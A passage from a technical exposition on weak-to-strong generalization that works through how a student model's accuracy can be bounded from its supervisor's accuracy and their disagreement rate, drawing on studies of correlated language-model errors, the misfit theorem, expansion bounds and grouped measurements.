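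As a result, a student who is right on about 735 questions and one who is right on 900 have the same correlation with the supervisor, 0.509. The first student gets 82 questions wrong that the supervisor gets right, and the second gets none of the supervisor's right answers wrong. An observer who knew *a*, *d* and *ρ* exactly still could not tell the two students apart. When *ρ* is above 0.509, only one student accuracy is possible, because the other solution would need the student to miss a negative number of the questions the supervisor gets right.

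Knowing *ρ* can still show that the student is more accurate than its supervisor. In the running example, the student is more accurate whenever *ρ* is below 0.524. But values below 0.488 are incompatible with the data, so *ρ* would have to fall within a range less than 0.04 wide.

The lower limit is useful in its own right, because it comes from the two observed numbers alone. If the supervisor is right on more than half of a set of yes/no questions and *d* is below 1 − *a*, then

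*ρ* ≥ √((*a* − *d*)(1 − *a* − *d*)/(*a*(1 − *a*)))

An observer can therefore prove, without knowing the true answers, that the errors are strongly correlated, and can reject any outside estimate of *ρ* below this limit.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Researchers who compare models often use a different measure of overlap. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann developed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to find out whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. They count the share of trials on which both observers are right or both are wrong, *c*, and compare it with the share they would expect from independent observers of the same accuracy, *e*. Error consistency is

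*κ* = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

The adjustment is necessary because accurate observers are often right on the same trials by chance. Two independent observers who are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of trials, compared with 50% if each is right half the time.

On a yes/no test, *κ* is the fraction by which disagreement falls short of what independence predicts. An observer who knows *κ* can therefore divide *d* by 1 − *κ* and use the independence formula:

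*s* = (*a* − *d*/(1 − *κ*))/(2*a* − 1)

Unlike *ρ*, error consistency (*κ*) leaves only one possible accuracy for the student, unless *a* is exactly one half. The student with 735 right answers has a *κ* of 0.51, and the one with 900 has a *κ* of 0.41. The estimate of *κ* has to be good, though, because when *κ* is near 0.5 in the running example, being off by 0.05 changes the student's calculated accuracy by about ten percentage points.

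Measuring *κ* that precisely takes many questions whose true answers are known. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials per classifier and accuracies near 75%. It advises against accuracies above 90%, which leave few errors to compare. It also reanalysed influential comparisons between neural networks and brains or behaviour, and found many of the results statistically unreliable.

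Goel and colleagues point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if their answers differ. Their alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts only identical answers as agreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, which gives the chance that the models would agree if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. They then subtract the agreement expected from independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, and rescale the result as in error consistency. CAPA equals error consistency when there are only two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them.

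A published CAPA score can't directly replace *κ* in the formula above, because uncertainty lowers the score even when two models always choose the same answer. If two identical models each give one option 60% and the other 40%, answers drawn from those probabilities would agree only 52% of the time.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 language models on 11,828 MMLU-Pro questions and 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. It also appeared with error consistency, but not with a third measure based on the distance between probability distributions. Similarity increased only slightly on the hardest questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend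 was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that step.

Similar mistakes also distort grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the true answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

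### How often two wrong answers coincide

Error consistency and *ρ* describe whether two models fail on the same questions. For tests with more than two options, the formulas also need the same-wrong rate, *m*. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *m* on two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

One leaderboard, Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other leaderboard, from Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. The rate was higher than random for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

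The same-wrong rate varies widely between pairs of models. Two models on Helm from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. In a regression, sharing a developer raised the same-wrong rate by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture added another eight. The rate also depended on the models' accuracy. The regression predicts a rate of about 74% for two Helm models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

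Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found an even higher figure. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, and the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, then two failing models agreed with each other somewhat less often. The models' answers clustered more by ability than by provider. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

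*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared models' wrong answers on graduate-level science questions. In this small exploratory comparison, GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, even after allowing for how often each model picks each option.

The next table puts these values into the formulas for a supervisor with 700 right answers. It uses 200 disagreements for containment and 340 for independence because no single count suits both cases.

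| Same-wrong rate *m* | Right answers under containment | Right answers under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, random choice among three wrong options | 700 | 933 |
| 0.42, average on Hugging Face | 764 | 930 |
| 0.60, average on Helm | 833 | 923 |
| 0.87, Colombian law | 885 | 909 |
| 1, always the same wrong answer | 900 | 900 |

Under containment, the measured rates from 0.42 to 0.87 leave a range of 121 right answers. The student is ahead of its supervisor throughout this range, but containment already rules out its being behind.

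### Panels of models

If errors were independent, an observer could combine several supervisors and rely on the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about what follows from a short text. Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the true answer. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 on the three sets, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 on the first set.

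To express the loss, Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones:

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *k* = 9 and an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such judges would count as fewer than 2.6 votes. On the first set, the panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On the other two sets, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

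All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 questions. They were unanimous on 319 and all right on 290, so on 29 questions they all gave the same wrong answer. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which the human annotators had disagreed to a similar degree, to check whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation between judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, which suggests that shared difficulty explains little of it. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find difficult. The annotators were also especially divided on a third of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

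Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of 2.1%, and a more flexible version predicted 2.3%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above both predictions.

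Chen also proved that accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. In one case, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and each fails alone on a different quarter. In another case, no model fails on a quarter of the questions, and each of the three pairs fails together on a different quarter. The accuracies and correlations are identical, but all three models fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and never in the second. With only one supervisor and one student, the accuracies and *ρ* do determine how often both are wrong.

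A similar limit applies to numerical answers. Li and Cai show that if several supervisors share an error, we can learn from their disagreements only how their remaining errors differ. Adding more supervisors with the same shared error therefore doesn't help us detect it.

The formula for *d* in this section uses the correlation of right and wrong answers, so an observer has to check which correlation a source reports. In Chen's study, the correlation of right and wrong answers averaged 0.53 for the 67 models on mathematics. The average tetrachoric correlation, which describes hidden continuous scores assumed to underlie those answers, was 0.78.

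### Models from different families

A common remedy for shared errors is to take the checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They looked at false claims and measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same one. (Their test for contradictions, which finds some of these errors without true answers, belongs to a later section.)

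For most of the comparison they used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 across families, yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

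The effect was small because about half of the shared errors came from the term in the joint-error formula that would remain if the errors were independent, which depends only on the models' accuracy. Improving accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' own yes/no answers with probes, adjusted so that both accepted the same number of claims, shared errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1% even though the correlation did not fall.

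An estimate that assumes independent errors can be far off even when the correlation between errors is only 0.26. If a student and its supervisor each answer 700 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and their errors have correlation *ρ* = 0.26, they disagree on about 311 questions. The independence formula then gives the student 973 correct answers instead of 700.

### Whether the figures apply to a trained student

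Most of these measurements compare models that companies trained separately. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment is trained directly on its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so its errors probably overlap more with its supervisor's.

Agreement rates support that expectation. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, so each model's score was its rate of agreement with that judge. Models more accurate than the judge scored below their true accuracy. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the students were also generally more accurate than their supervisors, but their agreement with the supervisor fell below their accuracy in only a handful of settings. A separately trained model that is more accurate than a supervisor therefore seems to correct more of the supervisor's errors than it repeats, while a student trained on the supervisor's labels usually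 does not.

One reason is that training on a teacher's probabilities, instead of its final answers, pushes the student to give a wrong option some probability whenever the teacher does. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) derives this from the gradient and finds that imperfect teachers pass on their errors disproportionately; the worse they fit the data, the stronger this effect. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every option removes the effect.

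How much a student copies its teacher's errors also depends on the training method, so even a fixed pair of models has no single error correlation. In another of the list-shortening experiments by Li and colleagues, the teacher made the mistake in only 2.25% of its outputs. After 84 training steps, a student trained with forward KL made it in about 1.5% of its outputs, while one trained with reverse KL made it in none of 6,400.

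For the weak-to-strong students of Goel and colleagues, the correlation *ρ* between the student's errors and the supervisor's is roughly 0.60, estimated from the average accuracies and group sizes in the section on containment. This is higher than any average above for separately trained models, and the lower limit from *a* and *d* alone is 0.59. But the errors of the strong model trained on true answers had a correlation of about 0.57 with those of the same supervisors, even though it didn't learn from their labels, so copying may explain only a small part of the overlap.

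Other features of the experiment could account for much of the rest. The averages cover 15 tasks of unequal difficulty, which raises the correlation as the mixture of easy and hard questions did earlier. The supervisor and the strong model had also learned from the same labelled examples. Gorbett and colleagues found that training two probes on separate rather than shared examples lowered their error correlation by 0.043 for one kind of probe and barely changed it for the other.

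Measuring the correlation between the models' errors before training isn't enough either, because training changes the errors and the formula uses their correlation afterwards. The initial similarity does help predict how much a student will gain. Goel and colleagues found that students improved more over their own starting accuracy on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models.

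The experiment also doesn't provide a same-wrong rate for trained students, because all its questions had two options, which makes *m* always 1. A student that imitates its supervisor's labels should repeat the supervisor's particular wrong answers more often than a separately trained model does, so the leaderboard values of 0.42 and 0.60 are probably too low for such a student.

The average correlations that Kohli found, 0.33 to 0.39, are impossible in the running example, where the data imply a correlation of at least 0.488. If an observer instead takes 0.60, the estimate from Goel and colleagues' students, as an upper limit, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.9. With no assumption about the errors, the range is 0.5 to 0.9.

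## Assumptions about how the student was trained

The assumptions so far concern the student's errors, which an observer without the true answers cannot see. But the observer often knows how the developer trained the student. Training usually picks, from all the students a model could become, the one that best matches the supervisor's labels. If this limited where the student could go wrong, knowing the training procedure might replace a separate assumption about lost or corrected items.

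### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for tasks with numerical answers. Write *f* for the true answer to a question, *g* for the supervisor's answer, *h* for the student's answer and E for the average over all questions. The misfit is E[(*g* − *h*)²], the mean squared difference between the supervisor's and the student's answers. It is the numerical counterpart of the disagreement rate, and computing it requires no true answers. The theorem is

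E[(*h* − *f*)²] ≤ E[(*g* − *f*)²] − E[(*g* − *h*)²]

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, but it assumes that training finds the permitted student with the smallest misfit. The permitted students must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted students is also permitted. This holds if the developer freezes most of the model and trains only a final linear layer. The truth must also be one of the permitted students.

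Suppose there are two equally common questions, the true answer to both is 4, and the student can only give the same number for both. The supervisor answers 3 and 7, so the student's best match is 5. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the misfit is 4, and the student's error is 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student can't reproduce the inconsistency between the supervisor's answers, but it does reproduce their average, which is one too high.

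The proof treats each set of answers as a point in space and the mean squared difference as a squared distance.

1. Write *g* − *f* as (*g* − *h*) + (*h* − *f*) and square it. The supervisor's error is then the misfit plus the student's error plus a cross term, 2E[(*g* − *h*)(*h* − *f*)]. The theorem holds exactly when the cross term is not negative.
2. Consider a student that lies a small fraction *t* of the way from *h* to the truth, *h* + *t*(*f* − *h*). This student is permitted, because the set is convex and contains both *h* and *f*.
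3. Its squared distance from the supervisor is E[(*g* − *h*)²] + 2*t*E[(*g* − *h*)(*h* − *f*)] + *t*²E[(*h* − *f*)²]. No permitted student is closer to the supervisor than *h*, so the last two terms cannot add up to less than zero.
4. Divide those two terms by *t* and let *t* shrink to zero. What remains is E[(*g* − *h*)(*h* − *f*)] ≥ 0.

Geometrically, the line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the theorem is Pythagoras's theorem with an inequality in place of the equality. If the permitted students are exactly the linear functions of some fixed features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's gain equals the misfit.

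Without these premises, the supervisor's error and the misfit constrain the student's error much less. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so the square root of the student's error differs from the square root of the supervisor's error by at most the square root of the misfit. With a supervisor error of 5 and a misfit of 4, this allows a student error anywhere from 0.06 to 17.9, while the theorem lowers the upper limit to 1.

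The result depends heavily on the premise that the student can represent the truth. Suppose the supervisor still answers 3 and 7 and the student 5 and 5, as in the example, but the true answers are 2 and 6, which the student cannot represent. The misfit is still 4, but the supervisor's error is now 1 and the student's is 5, so the student is worse by exactly the misfit.

In simulated tasks, Charikar and colleagues trained the last layer of an eight-layer network on the answers of a two-layer network, and the student's gain over its supervisor almost exactly equaled the misfit between them. When they swapped the roles, making the better network the supervisor, the student was less accurate than its supervisor by about the misfit. The larger network isn't always the better one. When they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the eight-layer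 network learned a worse representation than the two-layer network and lost accuracy as a student.

They also proved a version of the theorem for when the truth lies slightly outside the permitted set and the number of training examples is limited. It adds error terms that shrink as the truth gets closer to the set and the number of examples grows. These terms were not small in their experiments on predicting properties of molecules, which used a large student and eight much smaller supervisors. On one dataset, the students' average errors were above the theorem's limit for all eight supervisors, for example 1.07 against a limit of 0.90. On another, the limit was negative for four supervisors, which is impossible for a squared error. The limit was still useful for ranking supervisors, since the one with the lowest limit produced the best student on two of three datasets.

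### Yes/no answers

To apply the theorem to accuracy, code yes as 1 and no as −1. Two different answers then have a squared difference of 4, so the student's error is 4(1 − *s*), the supervisor's is 4(1 − *a*) and the misfit is 4*d*. The theorem's inequality becomes

*s* ≥ *a* + *d*

Since *s* can never exceed *a* + *d*, it would have to equal *a* + *d*, as it does under error containment.

The cross term shows why. The product (*g* − *h*)(*h* − *f*) is zero unless the student's answer differs from both the supervisor's and the true one. On a yes/no question, the supervisor is then right and the student wrong, so the question is a lost item, and the product is −4. Therefore

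E[(*g* − *h*)(*h* − *f*)] = −4*u*

The theorem requires this average to be at least zero, which is possible only if *u* = 0. For yes/no answers, the right angle in the proof is equivalent to error containment.

However, the theorem does not show that containment holds, because students that answer only yes or no do not form a convex set. The midpoint between yes and no is 0, which is not an answer. The proof's second step requires a student that is slightly closer to the truth on every question the trained student gets wrong, and no such student exists.

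Training that picks the permitted student closest to the supervisor can produce a student much less accurate than the supervisor, even when a perfectly accurate student is permitted. In one example, the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 questions and two students are permitted. The first is right on every question, so it disagrees with the supervisor on 300. The second repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes and gets another 200 questions wrong, so it disagrees on only 200. Training picks the second student, which is right on 500 questions.

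For such students, the theorem shows only that the trained student agrees with the supervisor at least as often as the correct answers do, so *d* is at most 1 − *a*. The section on containment showed that a student can easily meet this condition while losing many items.

Most classifiers first compute a number and then turn it into an answer. The theorem can hold for the number without guaranteeing anything about the answer. Suppose a test has two kinds of question and the student can choose any number for each kind. The set of possible pairs is then convex and contains the truth. The student minimizes the misfit by averaging the supervisor's answers within each kind.

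| Kind of question | Number of questions | True answer | Supervisor right on | Student's number | Student right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | yes | 180 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 600 | no | 520 | −0.73 | 600 |

The supervisor's squared error is 1.2, the misfit is 0.67 and the student's squared error is 0.53, as the theorem predicts. But the student answers no to every question, and its accuracy is 0.6, compared with the supervisor's 0.7. It disagrees with the supervisor on 260 questions, so an observer who read the theorem as a statement about accuracy would credit it with 960 right answers. Averaging removes the supervisor's errors where it is usually right, but also removes its right answers where it is usually wrong.

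Charikar and colleagues say their theorems do not cover classification. They point out that any misfit moves the student towards the truth under their premises, but that the kind of disagreement may matter in classification.

### Other losses and weaker premises

Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, which scores the probabilities a model assigns and penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this loss. The geometric argument also works for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared error and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions. The student's cross-entropy against the truth is then at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus the KL divergence from student to supervisor.

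The truth must still be among the permitted students, and training must minimise the KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction. Even simple classifiers can violate the convexity assumption, because the average of two logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of *k* classifiers on top of the strong model, which leaves an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

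The researchers tested this with GPT-2 as the supervisor, three larger GPT-2 models as students, 100 classifiers per student and four language datasets. Every student had a lower loss than the supervisor, and larger students had both more misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so using it as a lower limit would have overestimated the gain. One significant reason was that the students could not represent the truth, since even strong models trained on true answers had a substantial loss. When the researchers measured errors against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true answers, misfit and gain matched more closely.

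Accuracy did not fall as the students grew larger on three of the four datasets, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju stress that their theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, assume neither convexity nor the premise about the truth. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a newly trained supervisor and student, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, plus an explicit residual. For squared error, the residual is twice the product of the student's root-mean-square error, which is unknown, and the root-mean-square distance between the student's answers and the average answers of all the supervisors that could have led to that student.

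If the student matches this average, the residual is zero and the gain equals the misfit. But when the student and supervisors answer only yes or no, that gain is always zero. The average of the supervisors' answers is a yes or a no only if they all agree, so a student can match it only by giving the same answers as they do, which makes the misfit zero.

For numerical answers, they prove that a very large student reaches the ideal case in an example with linear supervisors. There, the supervisors' answers are almost entirely random variation between training runs, which averages out to nearly zero, and the student improves by discarding part of that variation. An error that all the supervisors share would not average out. Shared errors seem to be the bigger problem in practice, since in experiments on product reviews with GPT-2 and Qwen models, the systematic part of the students' loss was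 much larger than the part that varied between runs.

The analysis also led them to combine cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor and is less sensitive to the supervisor's confidence. When a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion on human preferences between chat replies, one such combination raised the student's accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%, though measuring that improvement required the human labels.

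A bound with even weaker premises no longer guarantees that the student improves on the supervisor. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) place the student's loss within *C*√*D* of the supervisor's, where *D* is the KL divergence between their predictions and *C* is a constant. Like the interval *a* ± *d*, this range does not determine whether the student or the supervisor is better. The researchers conclude that weak-to-strong training may limit the student's gain, because it minimises the disagreement that a large gain requires.

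They prove a similar bound for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On yes/no questions, the expected calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most √(1 − e^(−*D*)). Even a divergence *D* of 0.1 allows a difference of up to 0.31, which is large for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. In their tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models, more capable supervisors produced more accurate students, but the students' calibration error fell and then rose as the supervisors got larger.

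### Students that cannot copy the mistakes alone

The misfit theorem relies on the shape of the set of permitted students, while another approach relies on similarities between questions. To repeat a supervisor's mistake on one film review, a student may also have to misjudge similar reviews that the supervisor labelled correctly. Copying the mistake would then reduce the student's agreement with the supervisor on those similar reviews, so training need not favour it.

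Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a bound. They give each question a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases with the same true answer, and call a student robust on a question if it gives the same answer to all its neighbours. The bound also relies on expansion by a factor *c*, which means that if the student is right and robust on a given share of the questions the supervisor gets right, the neighbours of those questions make up at least *c* times that share of the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

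A robust student is right on those neighbours too. Its accuracy on the questions the supervisor gets wrong is therefore at least *c* times its accuracy on those the supervisor gets right:

*v*/(1 − *a*) ≥ *c*(*a* − *u*)/*a*

This gives the smallest possible share of corrected items, which the section on students that correct at least half of the errors had to assume. For a fully robust student on a yes/no test, the bound is

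*s* ≥ *a* − *d* + 2*c*(1 − *a*)(*a* − *d*)/(*a* − *c*(1 − *a*))

Lang and colleagues also give a simpler, looser version, in which the student's error is at most *d* + (1 − *a*)(1 − 1.5*c*). Both versions apply separately to each group of questions that share a true answer, and add a penalty for questions on which the student is not robust.

In the running example, *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, and we assume that these rates are the same for true yeses and true noes. If *c* = 0.5, the student corrects at least 136 errors and is right on at least 773 questions, so it is more accurate than its supervisor. The simpler version guarantees 725. The break-even value of *c* is 0.39. If *c* were above 0.67, the student would have to correct more than 200 errors, so the assumption would be inconsistent with the data. If the student is not fully robust, each percentage point of non-robust questions lowers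 the guarantee for *c* = 0.5 by about 0.55 points, and the student is no longer certain to be more accurate than its supervisor once 13.3% of questions are non-robust.

When *c* = 1, the lower limit is (*a* − *d*)/(2*a* − 1), the formula for independent errors. Lang and colleagues generalise an older result by Blum and Mitchell, in which the student and the supervisor use different parts of each example, and the parts are independent once the true answer is fixed. Expansion is then complete, and the student cannot distinguish the examples the supervisor mislabelled from those it labelled correctly.

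Whether a student can copy the supervisor's mistakes depends on how it represents the questions. In the film-review experiment, the supervisor was a rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. It left 94% of reviews unlabelled. A student that counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, including its mistakes. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on a pretrained model's representation of each review's meaning, and this classifier could not fit the labels exactly. The table shows their results for the reviews that the rule labelled, using the worst student figures from five training runs. The range allowed by *a* and *d* alone is calculated from their figures.

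| True answer | Supervisor right | Disagreement | Expansion | Range without expansion | Lower limit with expansion | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 89% | 12% | 0.85 | 77% to 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Positive | 67% | 29% | 0.50 | 38% to 96% | 63% | 65% |

For negative reviews, expansion implies that the student is more accurate than the supervisor, which matches the measured result. For positive reviews, the lower limit is below the supervisor's accuracy, and the student was slightly less accurate than the supervisor. The limits are close to the measured accuracies in both cases, although this is a single dataset with a very crude supervisor. The limits also match the formula for a fully robust student, which includes no penalty for inconsistent answers to paraphrases.

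An observer can check robustness without knowing the true answers by giving the student paraphrased questions and counting how often its answer changes. A version of the bound that requires a stronger form of expansion allows some changes, as long as the student gives most questions the same answer as most of their neighbours.

Expansion is harder to check because its definition separates the supervisor's right answers from its wrong ones. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample can reveal it, but their sample therefore has true labels. In the experiment, they also used a classifier trained on true answers to make sure that paraphrases kept their meaning. Even counting disagreements separately for positive and negative reviews requires knowing each review's true label.

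The bound depends on the worst case over all students that training could produce, which is intractable to find exactly. Lang and colleagues instead used the smallest expansion among five students they trained. Another possible student could have a lower expansion, so the measured expansion and the guaranteed accuracy may both be too high.

### What remains unknown about the gain

Li and Cai separate what an observer can calculate from what depends on the truth. Their theory covers squared error and students that depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear layer on top of a frozen model. For one supervisor and its student, the gain, which is the supervisor's error minus the student's, is

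E[*g*²] − E[*h*²] − 2E[*f*(*g* − *h*)]

The observer can compute the first two terms from the answers alone. The third depends on the truth, but only through the truth's projection onto *g* − *h*, the part of the supervisor's answers that the student did not absorb. That projection is the only number the observer is missing.

For yes/no answers coded as 1 and −1, the calculable part disappears because E[*g*²] and E[*h*²] are both 1. The unknown overlap then determines the whole gain in accuracy, *s* − *a* = E[*f*(*h* − *g*)]/2, which is the fraction of items corrected minus the fraction lost.

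Li and Cai use three independent fair coin flips, *p*, *q* and *r*, each equal to 1 or −1, to build the two indistinguishable worlds described in the first section. The student can represent combinations of *p* and *q* but not *r*. The supervisor answers 2*p* + *q* + *r*, so the student learns 2*p* + *q*. The truth is *p*/2 + *r* in one world and −*p*/2 − *r* in the other.

| | Truth *p*/2 + *r* | Truth −*p*/2 − *r* |
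|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

In both worlds the student drops the *r* in the supervisor's answer. This *r* is correct in the first world and has the wrong sign in the second. The calculable part of the gain is 6 − 5 = 1, and the unknown part subtracts 2 in the first world and adds 2 in the second. The misfit theorem describes the case where the truth contains no *r*. The student can then represent the truth, so the unknown part is zero and the gain is 1, equal to the misfit.

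If we know that training made the supervisor the best linear fit to the true answers on its own features, we can learn from its answers everything about the truth that those features can express. Li and Cai prove that the student's gain can then be calculated without true answers only if the student's predictions contain nothing outside the supervisor's features. But such a student cannot improve on the supervisor, which is already the best linear fit on those features. To do better, a student has to use features the supervisor lacks, and we cannot tell from the supervisor's answers whether these bring the student closer to the truth.

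An observer can still reach a verdict with a limit on the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. Let λ be the largest possible root-mean-square size of that part. For students that find the closest match in a linear set, Li and Cai show that the sharp interval for the gain is

misfit ± 2λ√misfit

In the two worlds, the misfit is 1 and the unrepresentable part, *r*, has size 1, so the interval runs from −1 to 3, and its ends are the two gains above. With λ = 0.25, it would run from 0.5 to 1.5, and the student would certainly be better. In general, the gain is certain to be positive if the square root of the misfit is more than 2λ. An observer with a rough guess at the truth can instead bound the guess's error in the directions the student cannot represent, which may narrow the interval.

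Finding λ requires information beyond the two answer sheets. The most direct way is to train the same student on true answers and measure the remaining error, which is λ². The strong models that Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained on true answers still had a substantial loss, so assuming λ is zero would be risky.

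## What further measurements add

Every assumption so far limits how many items the student loses or corrects. Sometimes an observer can get such a limit from data instead, such as a more detailed record of the supervisor's accuracy or the true answers to a small sample of questions.

### Splitting the questions into groups

If the audit recorded the supervisor's accuracy separately for several kinds of question, such as different school subjects, the observer can count the disagreements in each group, calculate an interval for the student's accuracy in each, and average the intervals, weighted by group size. The two groups in this yes/no test are equally large, so their intervals get equal weight.

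| Questions | Supervisor accuracy | Disagreement rate | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second group | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Average of the two intervals | | | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The pooled figures are consistent with a student half as accurate as the supervisor, but the averaged interval starts at 0.7, so the student must be more accurate than the supervisor.

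Averaging by group never widens the interval. Each group's lower end is |*a* − *d*|, using that group's *a* and *d*. An average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so the averaged lower end is at least as high as the pooled one. The upper end is 1 − |1 − *a* − *d*|, and by the same inequality averaging never raises it. The averaged interval is also sharp, because for every value in a group's interval some answer key gives the student that accuracy, and we can choose each group's key separately.

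Chen and colleagues prove more generally that merging categories of data never shrinks the set of possible values, as long as the restrictions on the merged data follow from those on the detailed data. In their toxicity example, using the separate error rates of three models gave an interval about half as wide as using only the number of models that flagged each response.

However, splitting often doesn't narrow the interval. Suppose the running example consists of two equal groups, with supervisor accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 and disagreement rates of 0.1 and 0.3. The groups' intervals are 0.8 to 1 and 0.2 to 0.8. They average to 0.5 to 0.9, the same as without the split. The lower end rises only if *d* is larger than *a* in some groups and smaller in others. The upper end falls only if *a* + *d* is above 1 in some groups and below 1 in others.

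The measurements can show that the student is more accurate than the supervisor only if, in at least one group, the student's lowest possible accuracy is above the supervisor's accuracy. This requires yes/no questions and a group in which the supervisor is usually wrong, for the same reasons as with a single set of questions. If the questions in the table had four options, the student's accuracy in the second group could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Its average accuracy could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, so it might be less accurate than the supervisor. Even on the yes/no test, reversing the supervisor's answers in the second group would make 90% of its answers correct across all questions, which is the most the student could achieve.

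Grouping the questions can also show that a student is less accurate than its supervisor, even if the supervisor is usually right in every group. Suppose the supervisor in the running example is right on 290 of 300 easy questions and 410 of 700 hard ones, and the student disagrees with it on 150 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The supervisor is wrong on only 10 easy questions, so the student can be right on at most 10 of the 150 easy disagreements. Adding the 150 easy questions where they agree gives at most 160. On hard questions, the student is right on at most 460, which would require it to be right in all 50 disagreements. Its total is between 500 and 620, below the supervisor's 700.

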